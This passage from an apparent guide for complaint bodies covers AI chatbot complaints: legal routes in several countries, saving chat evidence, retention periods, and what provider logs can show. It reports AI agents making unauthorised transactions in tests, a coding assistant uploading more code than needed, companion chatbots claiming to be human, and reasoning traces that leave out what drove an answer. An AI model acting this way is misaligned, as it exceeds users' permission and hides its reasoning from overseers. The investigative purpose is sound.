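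The decision is useful to complaint bodies because Rivers reached it without technical evidence. Air Canada told him nothing about how its chatbot worked, so he could not tell whether it used a general-purpose model or a fixed script, but his decision did not depend on the answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, treats the ruling as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

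The *Moffatt* decision carries limited legal weight, however. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to fellow legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Neither side had a lawyer, as Moffatt appeared alone and an employee represented the airline. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the decision. Whoever supplied the chatbot was not a party, so the decision does not establish when a supplier is liable.

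Only part of the reasoning would help the man who took ibuprofen. A provider can hardly deny that its chatbot is part of its service. But it could dispute that it owed a duty of care to someone using a free product. It could also dispute that he was reasonable to rely on what the chatbot said about a blood thinner after being warned that it made mistakes. Some courts may be willing to hold providers responsible. A University of Technology Sydney newsletter (UTS, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false and harmful statements in its AI search results.

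### The European Union

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not a customer and have not been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures.

Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and gives the complainant no right to compensation or to a ruling on what happened to them. The Lyon dentist would be better off complaining to her data protection authority, which has to investigate as far as is appropriate. If it has not told her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, she can go to court.

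A complaint under Article 85 must also concern a breach of the Act, which contains no general duty to give correct answers. Many of the Act's most demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. If the warfarin patient lived in Cork, he would struggle to identify a provision that the chatbot's provider had breached.

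The 2026 regulation also changed who supervises products like the one he used. It entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act against a product if the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the product and its model. Previously, its powers over products built on a provider's own model were not exclusive and did not extend to corporate groups. The amendments also gave it sole responsibility for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the new arrangement from 2 August 2026.

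Exceptions apply to AI in certain regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and to some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Deployers outside the provider's corporate group also stay under national supervision. The AI Office would therefore normally handle a complaint about a model developer's own chatbot, while an Irish authority would handle one about a Dublin letting agency's use of a chatbot. If the agency's software supplier had built the chatbot on another company's model, national authorities would normally supervise the supplier as well.

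After an Article 85 complaint, the AI Office can require information from a company even before it opens a formal investigation. It can order the company to give access to a system, explain it and preserve relevant data, and it can impose fines. One office that receives complaints from 27 countries about the same chatbot is more likely to notice a pattern than 27 authorities with a few complaints each.

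If the man in Cork complains to an Irish authority, it can refer the matter to the AI Office only if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and it replies to a national contact point rather than to him. It may use the information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so he cannot count on it as evidence in a claim for compensation. Equality bodies and similar authorities can request documents separately under Article 77.

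A complainant who wants compensation would normally have to go to court. A revised EU directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product, but it covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

In Europe, Tan writes, the Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with online platforms to independent certified bodies, which must decide within 90 days. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, had decided 1,500 cases by August 2026 and ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of them. That suggests outside review is worth having, although people probably appeal only the decisions they think are wrong. The scheme covers matters such as deleted posts and suspended accounts, so it would not help someone who had followed a chatbot's bad advice.

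### The United Kingdom

Britain has ombudsmen for particular sectors, and they can take a complaint about AI if the deployer belongs to one of them. Letting agents in England must join a redress scheme, so the woman who was looking for a flat could complain to the agency's scheme about bad service. If she wants a finding of discrimination, she will probably have to go to court, because the Equality and Human Rights Commission can support a case but does not decide one. If an NHS trust had offered the chatbot that advised the man on ibuprofen, he could have used the NHS complaints procedure and then gone to the health service ombudsman.

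But he used a consumer chatbot, which no ombudsman covers. Ofcom enforces Britain's online safety law, but its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* says it has no power to resolve individual complaints about online safety, telecoms or post. It does have that power for television and radio.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined this problem in its September 2026 report. Its online summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), reports that British laws capable of covering AI apply mainly at the point of deployment, so responsibility falls on the organisations that use a system rather than on those that designed it. The outcome in *Moffatt* and the nurse's complaint against her bank both fit this description. The arrangement works tolerably well for complainants when there is a deployer, but badly when there isn't.

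The committee wants a single regulator that would be the central point of contact for people with concerns about AI and could set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. They include requiring every company in a high-risk system's supply chain to look for risks to human rights, and giving a regulator the power to take systems off the market.

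The government had still not published a reply on 17 November 2026, three days after its deadline. The next day a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which named liability and redress as one of ten gaps in the British approach to AI regulation.

### Australia

Australia has the best figures on people whom no scheme can help, because its telecoms ombudsman counts them. The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's *Digital platforms complaints insights* reports that more than 1,500 people complained to the ombudsman about social media and other digital platforms between January 2023 and August 2025. Evensen's *Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman calls on government to expand powers* gives the exact figure as 1,537. The ombudsman had to turn them all away. Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and the pay-television company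 Hubbl accounted for 71 per cent of the disputes.

Complaints rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2024. In 2025 they rose by a further 20 per cent, to more than 700, according to AAP's *Triple zero outages and changes trigger more complaints*. These numbers are still small compared with the 53,834 phone and internet complaints in the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025-26*, but they must understate the problem, since few people bother to complain to a body that can't help them.

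The figures are good evidence that people need somewhere to complain about large technology companies, but weak evidence of demand for a specialist AI body. Information Age's *Where can you complain when big tech ignores you* reports that 36 per cent of the complaints concerned access to accounts, 34 per cent fees and charges, and 25 per cent faulty products and services. These categories do not separate out harm from a chatbot's answers, and most of the complaints are about the kind of billing and access problem that a telecoms ombudsman already handles.

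As in Britain, other routes depend on who deployed the model and what wrong is alleged. A bank's customer can complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. Someone alleging discrimination can go to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to broker a settlement but leaves any ruling to the courts. The information commissioner can order compensation for misuse of personal data. State tribunals hear many consumer claims, but a claimant may have trouble making an overseas provider take part.

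### The United States

The United States has no national ombudsman for AI products or for consumer services generally. The Federal Trade Commission collects reports from the public and sues companies for deceptive practices, but it does not resolve individual complaints. State attorneys general can sue too, and some of their offices will contact a company informally on a consumer's behalf. Even bank customers have less recourse than in Britain, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes their complaints to the bank for a response but does not decide who is right.

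Discrimination is the main exception. Federal law requires the housing department to investigate complaints of housing discrimination and try to conciliate them, so the woman with the Nigerian surname would have a clearer route in Chicago than in Leeds. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a similar role for job discrimination.

Most other people would have to bring a claim themselves. A provider's terms may require private arbitration instead of a lawsuit, often with an exception for small claims. Small claims court could suit the couple with the Lisbon tickets. The man with the stomach bleed would probably need a lawyer and a medical expert, and although his injury was serious, the compensation might be too small to pay for either.

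### Closing the gap

Governments could create an AI ombudsman, widen the remits of existing bodies, or set up a single AI regulator.

A dedicated ombudsman would be easy for the public to find. The woman would not need to know whether the agency, its software supplier or the model's developer was at fault, because the ombudsman could question all three. Its staff would learn to read activity logs and test models, skills that a property ombudsman with two AI cases a year would not develop. If providers had to join, people who use chatbots directly would have somewhere to take their complaints, which they lack now.

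But AI is becoming part of nearly every service, so an AI ombudsman's remit would have no clear limit. If a bank sends a customer a letter containing wrong information, she may not know whether a person or a model wrote it, and that should not decide which ombudsman she needs. The hard question in her case is about banking, just as the hard question about ibuprofen is medical. An office of AI specialists would need outside expertise on almost everything else.

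Widening the remits of existing bodies would keep that expertise in use. Rivers had no special AI powers in *Moffatt* and could decide the case under ordinary law. Australia's telecoms ombudsman wants the government to turn it into a Communications Ombudsman that also covers digital platforms. The consumer group ACCAN's *Growing digital platforms issues necessitate communications ombudsman* (2025) supports the idea. AAP reported that both the competition regulator and a government-commissioned review of online safety law have recommended a digital ombudsman scheme. In a survey by the Consumer Policy Research Centre, CPRC (2026), three in four Australians supported a free, independent body for disputes about digital services, but the survey did not mention its cost, so respondents had little reason to object.

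The telecoms ombudsman has an interest in its own expansion. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney were more cautious about the idea. UTS (2022) sorted complaints about Facebook by whether they involved a transaction or social behaviour, and by whether they were about another user or the platform. It concluded that a larger telecoms ombudsman could handle some of these complaints, but that others would still have no body clearly responsible for them, and that the change might make an already fragmented system worse. The same would be true of complaints about chatbots, since a refused refund would fit easily into a telecoms ombudsman's work but advice about warfarin would not.

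A single regulator could test a model before release, impose duties on its developer and withdraw it from sale, none of which an ombudsman can do. If a chatbot is giving thousands of people dangerous advice, these powers would do far more good than awards to the few who complain. The Joint Committee's strongest argument is that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which will often be a developer the complainant has never dealt with.

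However, regulators have to choose which cases to pursue, and they are unlikely to choose a case about one person's £540. Article 85 gives people a right to complain to a regulator but no right to an answer. Parliament could give a new AI regulator power to decide individual cases, as Ofcom has for broadcasting. The regulator would then have to judge complaints impartially while campaigning against the same companies, and complaints could crowd out its other work.

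The most promising arrangement is probably a general ombudsman for digital services, with compulsory membership for any company that offers a chatbot or agent directly to the public. Existing ombudsmen would still handle complaints about banks, phone companies and other businesses that deploy AI models, and could borrow the new ombudsman's technical staff. A regulator would still be needed for faults that affect many people. Compulsory membership matters more than the name of the body, because none of the consumer chatbot cases can proceed without it.

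Even then, the new ombudsman might not be the right place for the warfarin case. It could establish cheaply what the chatbot told him, but a claim for serious injury can far exceed what most schemes can award, and the provider would want to cross-examine his doctors. Parliament would have to decide whether the ombudsman should rule on such a claim or only establish the facts and leave compensation to a court.

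## Taking the complaint and saving the evidence

Working out which body can act may take weeks, and the company may delete the conversation in the meantime. A complaint body should therefore try to save the evidence on the day someone contacts it, even if it later sends the complaint elsewhere. Asking a company to keep a record that nobody needs later does little harm.

Suppose the man on warfarin asked a chatbot about ibuprofen on 9 June, went into hospital on 13 June and complains on 24 July, 45 days after the chat. The evidence an investigator can still find depends on which chatbot he used, how he had set it up and what he has deleted since.

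### The first conversation

The intake officer should start by telling the complainant to leave everything as it is. People who have had a bad experience with a chatbot may delete the chat or turn features off, and either can destroy evidence. According to Microsoft, for example, turning off personalisation makes its Copilot chatbot forget what it had remembered about the user, although past conversations stay. The complainant should also avoid asking the chatbot to explain itself, because the explanation would only be another generated reply and the exchange might add to the stored memory.

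The officer then asks:

- Which product did you use, and did you open it directly or inside another company's app or website?
- Which account were you signed in to? Was it free, paid for, or supplied by an employer or school?
- On what date and at what time did it happen, and in which time zone?
- What device were you using, and do you still have it?
- Was it an ordinary chat or a temporary one?
- Were memory, personalisation or custom instructions switched on?
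- Which other apps or accounts had you connected?
- Have you deleted anything, changed any settings or sent the company feedback since?
- What did you do after you read the reply, and when?
- What harm followed, and who else saw it or knew about it?

Some of these are easy to get wrong. People with both a work and a personal account may search the wrong one and conclude that the chat is gone. A temporary chat may still draw on earlier context, because OpenAI lets users personalise one with existing memories, custom instructions and plugins.

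The officer should ask the complainant what he did after reading the model's reply before anyone shows him a transcript. Once he has reread the reply, he may sincerely but wrongly remember relying on a sentence he only skimmed at the time. The investigator can also compare this first account with the record.

### What the complainant can supply

An account export is usually the best evidence a complainant can get without help, because it comes from the company's systems and contains whole conversations. ChatGPT exports have included a data file that lists an identifier and a time for each message, and the model behind each reply. Anyone can edit the file once it has been downloaded, so an investigator who has doubts can watch the complainant download a fresh copy during a video call.

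Exports also have gaps. Microsoft lets Copilot users export their history from a privacy dashboard, but the consumer app's file omits images, according to The Windows Club, a software help site. If the man had shown Copilot the ibuprofen packet through his phone's camera, Microsoft would not have stored the picture after the session ended.

The provider hosts the page behind a shared link, so the complainant cannot rewrite the replies. He can withdraw the link, so the investigator should save a copy of the chat on the day the link arrives. Anyone with the link can read the chat, so the investigator should also ask him not to post it publicly. A conversation identifier, which often appears in the chat's web address, helps the provider find the right record but proves nothing by itself.

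Records made by other people can be better evidence than anything from the chat. For the Lisbon tickets, the airline's confirmation email and the card statement show the time and the price. The man's hospital notes are good evidence of the bleed and when it began. A note from 13 June that he had taken ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice would also help, because he probably wasn't thinking about a complaint then. But it would still only be his account of what the chatbot told him.

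### Checking a screenshot against an export

Screenshots are easy to fake. Anyone can use a web browser's built-in tools to change the words on a page before capturing it, and the image will show no sign of the edit.

Phillips's *The Ticker Tape* quotes companion chatbots that claimed to be human and cites dated screenshots on file. Relying on screenshots is reasonable in an essay, but an investigator whose finding may cost a company money should check them against other evidence.

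Suppose the man's screenshot shows the reassuring reply, with the phone's clock at 21:16. The investigator asks for the original image file, because messaging apps often remove the hidden data that records when a screenshot was taken. She searches the export for an unusual phrase from the reply and compares the two texts word for word. The export puts the reply at 20:14. These files commonly record times in UTC, an hour behind British summer time, so he took the screenshot about two minutes after the reply appeared. She then reads the messages before and after the reply, looking for a warning that the screenshot doesn't show or an earlier request to leave warnings out.

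If the words don't match, the complainant may still be telling the truth. He may have edited his question or asked for a second answer, in which case the export may hold several versions of the exchange. He may have been using another account. Some products also remove a reply after displaying it if a safety filter catches it late. It can help to watch him scroll through the chat on a video call.

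A match shows only that two items the complainant supplied agree. If the provider disputes them, the investigator can send it the identifier and ask it to compare the text with its own log. Often the provider won't dispute them. In *Moffatt*, a screenshot was enough because Air Canada accepted that its chatbot had written the words.

The investigator should store the original files untouched and work on copies. She can also record each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so anyone can check later whether the file has changed.

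### How long companies keep chats

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both give the company up to 30 days to erase a chat after the user deletes it, with some exceptions. xAI (2025) set the same limit for its chatbot, Grok. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default retention period of 18 months for saved chats, and Microsoft sets the same default for Copilot.

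Businesses that build their own products usually connect to a model through a developer interface, which has separate data retention rules. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days as the standard period. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep prompts or replies after processing them. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept inputs and outputs from its especially capable Mythos-class models for 30 days since 9 June 2026, even for these customers.

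| Record | Stated retention period | 45 days after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or Grok: saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Survives |
| ChatGPT, Claude or Grok: deleted chat | Up to 30 days after deletion | Gone if the user deleted it in the first 15 days; otherwise a copy may remain |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, Grok private chat | Up to 30 days | Gone |
| Gemini or Copilot: saved chat | 18 months by default | Survives unless the user deleted it |
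| Gemini: temporary chat, or activity saving turned off | 72 hours | Gone |
| Gemini: chat seen by a human reviewer | Up to 3 years | May survive, but may be hard to link to the user |
| Claude: chat flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | May survive |
| OpenAI developer interface | Monitoring logs up to 30 days; some stored conversations until deleted | Logs normally gone; a stored conversation may survive |
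| Anthropic developer interface | 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Gone unless flagged |
| Business account with zero retention | None, apart from exceptions such as Anthropic's 30 days for Mythos-class models | Normally gone at the provider; the deployer may have a copy |

If the man used ChatGPT and did not delete the chat, he can still export it on 24 July. If he deleted it on 12 June, OpenAI should have erased its copy by 12 July. If he deleted it on 1 July, OpenAI has until 31 July to erase it, so a copy could exist for another week. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore the chat, but they might be able to stop the deletion. If he had used a temporary chat in Gemini, the 72-hour retention period would have ended on 12 June, the day before he went into hospital.

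Sending feedback can lead a company to keep a copy of a chat for longer. Anthropic keeps data associated with a thumbs-down for five years. If a Gemini user with activity saving turned off sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats and may keep them for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Someone who seeks help within a day could therefore preserve a copy by reporting the reply, though reviewers may read it.

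Employers often control the records of workplace accounts. Google lets administrators choose automatic deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months, and Microsoft lets them search stored Copilot chats and set their own retention rules. OpenAI keeps business customers' compliance logs for 30 days, so customers must download any they want to keep longer. An employee who complains about a workplace chatbot may therefore depend on the employer for the evidence, even if the complaint is against that employer.

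A company can also delete data suddenly. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that a researcher caught SpaceXAI's coding assistant uploading entire code repositories, far more than it needed. Elon Musk then announced that the company would delete all user data uploaded up to that point. Most customers probably wanted this, but a customer who needed to prove what the tool had taken would lose the company's copy.

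### Asking the company to keep its records

A preservation request asks a company to stop deleting particular records. For the man's case, it might read:

> We are examining a complaint about a reply from your chatbot at about 20:14 UTC on 9 June 2026. The account email is [address] and the conversation identifier is [identifier]. Please suspend deletion of this account's records from 8 to 13 June. These include deleted messages and alternative replies, the memory and settings in use at the time, activity in connected apps, safety flags and scores, and feedback. Please also keep a record of the model version and system prompt used, and ask your suppliers to do the same. Please tell us by 28 July what you have kept, what you had already deleted and when, and whom we should contact. We are not asking you to send us the records now.

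The last sentence makes the request easier to accept, because the company can keep the records without deciding yet whether to disclose them. The request needs a reply date because a chat deleted on 1 July could be gone by the end of the month. The list includes records the user never sees, because he cannot save them himself. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools. For the Lisbon booking, the request should therefore also cover every page the agent opened and every action it took.

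When asking a company to keep chats, citing its own policy helps. Anthropic's consumer policy allows it to keep chats "to resolve disputes", although its policy for business customers does not include those words. In the EU and the UK, the complainant may also have a right under Article 18 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people require a company to keep personal data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim.

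A complaint body without compulsory powers cannot force the company to suspend deletion, but companies can do so when they have to. During the *New York Times* copyright case in 2025, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was preserving even deleted and temporary chats under a court order. That obligation ended in September of that year.

The request must also go to whoever holds the data. The letting agency may have a zero-retention agreement with its model provider. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under these agreements the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In that case, the woman's best source would be the agency she is accusing. If the agency uses a Mythos-class model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, any retained data stays with that service, not Anthropic.

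### Requesting a copy

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the first copy is free. The company normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. California's privacy law allows 45 days, which can be extended by another 45. Australian organisations must respond within a reasonable period, which the regulator generally takes to be 30 days.

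These limits are too long to protect evidence. If the man asks for his data on 24 July, the company may not answer until 24 August, and by then it could have erased the chat he deleted on 1 July. He should send the preservation request first, then the access request on the same day.

A general request may return little more than the app's data download, so he should name the records he wants. Google lists "model thinking steps" and interaction logs among the data it collects, and a Gemini user could ask for both. Memory entries, safety flags and the dates of settings changes are also useful. The woman would send her request to the letting agency, which normally decides how to use its customers' data. Her colleague would have to make a separate request for the matching conversation.

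Companies typically release chats, uploaded files and account details. xAI, for instance, lets Grok users download their data from the settings menu and make further requests through a privacy portal, but warns that it may refuse some requests where the law allows. A company can withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy. The system prompt usually isn't personal data, and the company may no longer be able to link a de-identified chat to its user.

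Companies may also release less than they should. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that OpenAI had answered one person's access request without disclosing what data it had processed about them or where it came from. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may help in such disputes. The court held that a copy of someone's data must be faithful and intelligible, which can mean including extracts from documents if the data would make no sense without them. A complainant could argue that a chatbot's reply makes little sense without the messages before it.

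### People in crisis, children and bereaved families

If a caller may be in immediate danger, the officer should deal with that before taking the complaint. Officers need training for this and a crisis service they can call. The complaint body can then send a preservation request with little more than the caller's consent and the account's email address. Other questions can wait until the caller is well enough to answer them. The caller can usually export the chat history without opening the distressing chat, and a friend or adviser can help.

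A parent can usually complain for a young child, but the right to see the data belongs to the child. Teenagers may have told a chatbot things they would not tell their parents, so the investigator should ask them what they are willing to share and request only the relevant part of the chat. The investigator should ask what age the child gave when signing up, because a false date of birth may affect how the company handles the account. If the chat contains sexual images of the child, the investigator should contact the police and not ask for copies, because having them may be a crime.

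Bereaved families have weaker rights to data because the GDPR protects only living people, although some EU countries give relatives or heirs rights of their own. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the parents of a 15-year-old who had died were entitled to access her Facebook account because her contract with the company had passed to them as her heirs. A family might use the same argument to get chatbot conversations, but courts in other countries may not accept it.

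The person's phone or computer may be the quickest source of evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. Families should keep the device and its charger, avoid resetting it and take advice before using someone else's password. They should also leave the account open, because OpenAI treats closing an account like deleting a chat, and doing so normally starts the 30-day countdown to deletion. If a coroner is investigating a child's death in Britain, Ofcom can order some online services to preserve the child's data.

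### Complaints drafted with AI

Many people now use a chatbot to write their complaint. The Irish Office of the Ombudsman's *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* warns that these complaints are often long and full of irrelevant material, and generally take longer to handle. Manitoba Ombudsman's *Using AI Tools For Your Complaints* reports receiving complaints that cited laws from other provinces and countries, and its staff ask to speak to the complainant by phone. The NSW Ombudsman, in Australia, assesses complaints the same way whether or not the person used AI.

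These offices are right not to reject complaints drafted with AI, since it helps people who struggle to write. But when the complaint is about a chatbot, drafting it with AI can contaminate the evidence. The AI may add a plausible detail, such as a time or a warning, that the complainant never mentioned and doesn't notice. If he drafts the complaint in the account he is complaining about, the product may also save details from it to memory, which could affect later tests on that account. The officer should ask whether he used AI and have him describe what happened in his own words.

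### When the company fails

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, and many of its users have been children. The company filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 12 October 2026. It hoped to sell the platform as a going concern, but *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the platform would close if nobody made a suitable bid. Users might then have been unable to export anything from their accounts.

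The main legal dispute was whether the company could sell users' conversations. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) describes how the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. This ombudsman advises the court on a sale of personal data and does not handle complaints. The company answered that its privacy policy, which it had updated in July while looking for a buyer, already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

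The states also wanted nine conditions on the sale, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract for buyers. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The data included conversations about self-harm with "therapist" characters, users' IP addresses, and risk scores the company had given flagged users. A risk score could be vital to an investigator because it might show that the company's systems had identified a user as being in danger.

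On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the month before, as the winning bidder for the platform. The sale should close around 31 December if the court approves it at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. Adults' chat histories will move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not.

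An adult with a complaint should export the chats now and send preservation requests to both the old company and its buyer. The old company may still hold staff emails and safety records that are not part of the sale.

Families of younger users have a harder problem. Excluding children's data from the sale protects their privacy, but it leaves the evidence with a bankrupt company that has little money or reason to keep it. The company has not announced what it will do with those records. A complaint body could ask it to keep the files of named complainants under seal and delete the rest, which would also address most of the privacy objections. The complaint body should send copies of that request to the US Trustee and the attorneys general, who can raise it with the court before the sale closes.

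## What the provider's records can show

A company that has agreed to preserve its records may hold dozens about a single reply. Engineers designed most of them for fixing software, so an investigator has to know which are relevant to a complaint and how each can mislead.

Without the provider's records, investigators may be unable to establish what a model told a user. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. He said ChatGPT had told him that bromide could replace it, so he made the switch and was poisoned. His doctors had no log of the conversation. In a case report quoted by the AI Incident Database, they inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and acknowledged that they would never know exactly what it had told him. They questioned ChatGPT 3.5 themselves,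 but a new reply could show only what the model was capable of producing.

### Tracing a reply back to its causes

Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to which records matter. They took their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's management.

Their framework divides causes into the three layers described earlier. *System factors* are the same for every user and include the training data and methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's input and connects the model to tools). *Contextual factors* are specific to the interaction, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. *Cognitive errors* are the visible mistakes, which can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

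In the warfarin case, a reply that ignored the man's mention of warfarin would be an error of observation. A reply that acknowledged the warfarin but treated ibuprofen as safe to take with it would be an error of understanding. The underlying cause of either error might be, for example, that the man asked for short answers or that the company trained the model on ratings from users who disliked warnings.

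Ezell and colleagues then identify three kinds of information that help find the cause: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. This condensed version of their table shows which causes each kind can help identify.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | |
| User's messages | | Yes | |
| Web pages and other outside information | | Yes | |
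| Scaffolding logs | Yes | | |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replies and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and code | Yes | | |
| Settings and model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | | Yes | |

Settings and access mainly help to reconstruct the incident. The other records are most useful when read together. The reply may look sensible on its own, but an investigator who compares it with the man's message can see that it ignored the warfarin.

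The framework also separates what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model version, basic settings, links to published documentation and a description of each tool. The company would keep the complete logs, the training and change records, and the details of what the tools did. For severe incidents, it would also arrange secure access to the system.

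The EU AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, and most consumer chatbots fall outside that category, so companies would mostly have to adopt such logging voluntarily.

### The text the model processed

The conversation log records what the user and the chatbot wrote, and when, which is the basic question in most complaints. But either side can create a false impression by quoting an extract. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI over his death, and their *First Amended Complaint* quotes exchanges in which ChatGPT appears to encourage him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that the full history shows the chatbot directing him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since the parents allege that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.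 An investigator would have to see when ChatGPT directed him to seek help and what followed.

The messages may not show which model wrote a reply. When a safety filter flagged a prompt for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps passed it to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded this switch in a separate log event, not in the reply. An investigator should therefore ask for log events as well as messages.

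Even a complete set of messages may omit part of the text that the software assembled for the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. It places the assembled text second, after the contents of the processor's memory, because the text is usually lost when the request ends unless the provider logs it. A provider may offer to rebuild the text from stored messages and settings. The rebuilt text is useful, but the investigator should label it as a reconstruction.

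The system prompt can explain behaviour that the conversation doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which agents used workplace software. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of the relevant tests when it had no written instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, and in 7.4 per cent when it did. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But anyone investigating the Lisbon tickets would want to know whether the couple's agent had such instructions. The provider may mistakenly send the current system prompt instead of the one used in the conversation, or a template with gaps where the software inserts the date and the user's settings.

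Stored memory shows what the product had retained about the user before the chat. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory recorded their son's age as 16, which would matter if OpenAI argued that it had no sign he was a minor. But the model does not always receive a stored entry. Entries can also be wrong, since the model may have written them. For example, it could have saved "takes warfarin" as "takes heart medication".

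If the chatbot searched the web, the retrieved pages can show whether an error came from the source or from the chatbot's use of it. For example, the chatbot might have left out the exception from a page that said a few days of ibuprofen is safe unless the reader takes a blood thinner. The investigator needs the text as retrieved, because the page may have changed since. Businesses often connect chatbots to their own document stores, which also change. A link under a reply doesn't prove that the model received the whole page.

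For the woman looking for a flat, the equivalent record is the response from the agency's property database. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that offers generic advice when a usage limit stops it from looking up a customer's orders. A similar failure might have led the agency's chatbot to tell the woman there were no flats, regardless of her surname.

### What the company noticed

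Safety filters often score messages for categories such as self-harm or violence. These scores can show whether the company's software detected a danger, and other logs can show what it did next. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50 per cent confidence and 23 with over 90 per cent. It also alleges that an alarming photograph he uploaded on the day he died scored 0 per cent. If both allegations are true, the company had enough information to notice a pattern, and its filter missed one of the clearest signs of danger.

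An investigator should ask what score triggers action, and whether the company calculated the scores at the time or afterwards with a newer filter. A filter built to detect self-harm will not catch bad advice about painkillers, so a low score in the warfarin case would prove almost nothing.

Sometimes an employee or contractor reads a flagged chat and writes a note. These notes are better evidence of what people at the company knew than scores are, because a score may be stored without anyone reading it. However, a reviewer may see only part of the chat and may be checking it against a content policy, so a note of "no violation" beside the ibuprofen reply would not mean that anyone had checked the medical advice. A note written after the harm, such as one from 20 June about a bleed on 13 June, cannot show that the company missed a chance to prevent it.

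### Why a reasoning trace is not a confession

A reasoning trace is generated text, like the reply itself, and may not describe what produced that reply. Even if the trace behind the ibuprofen reply contains the line "He takes warfarin, but he wants short answers, so leave out the warning," the omission may have had another cause.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion that a wrong answer was right. He examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the answer the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4 per cent of these cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent.

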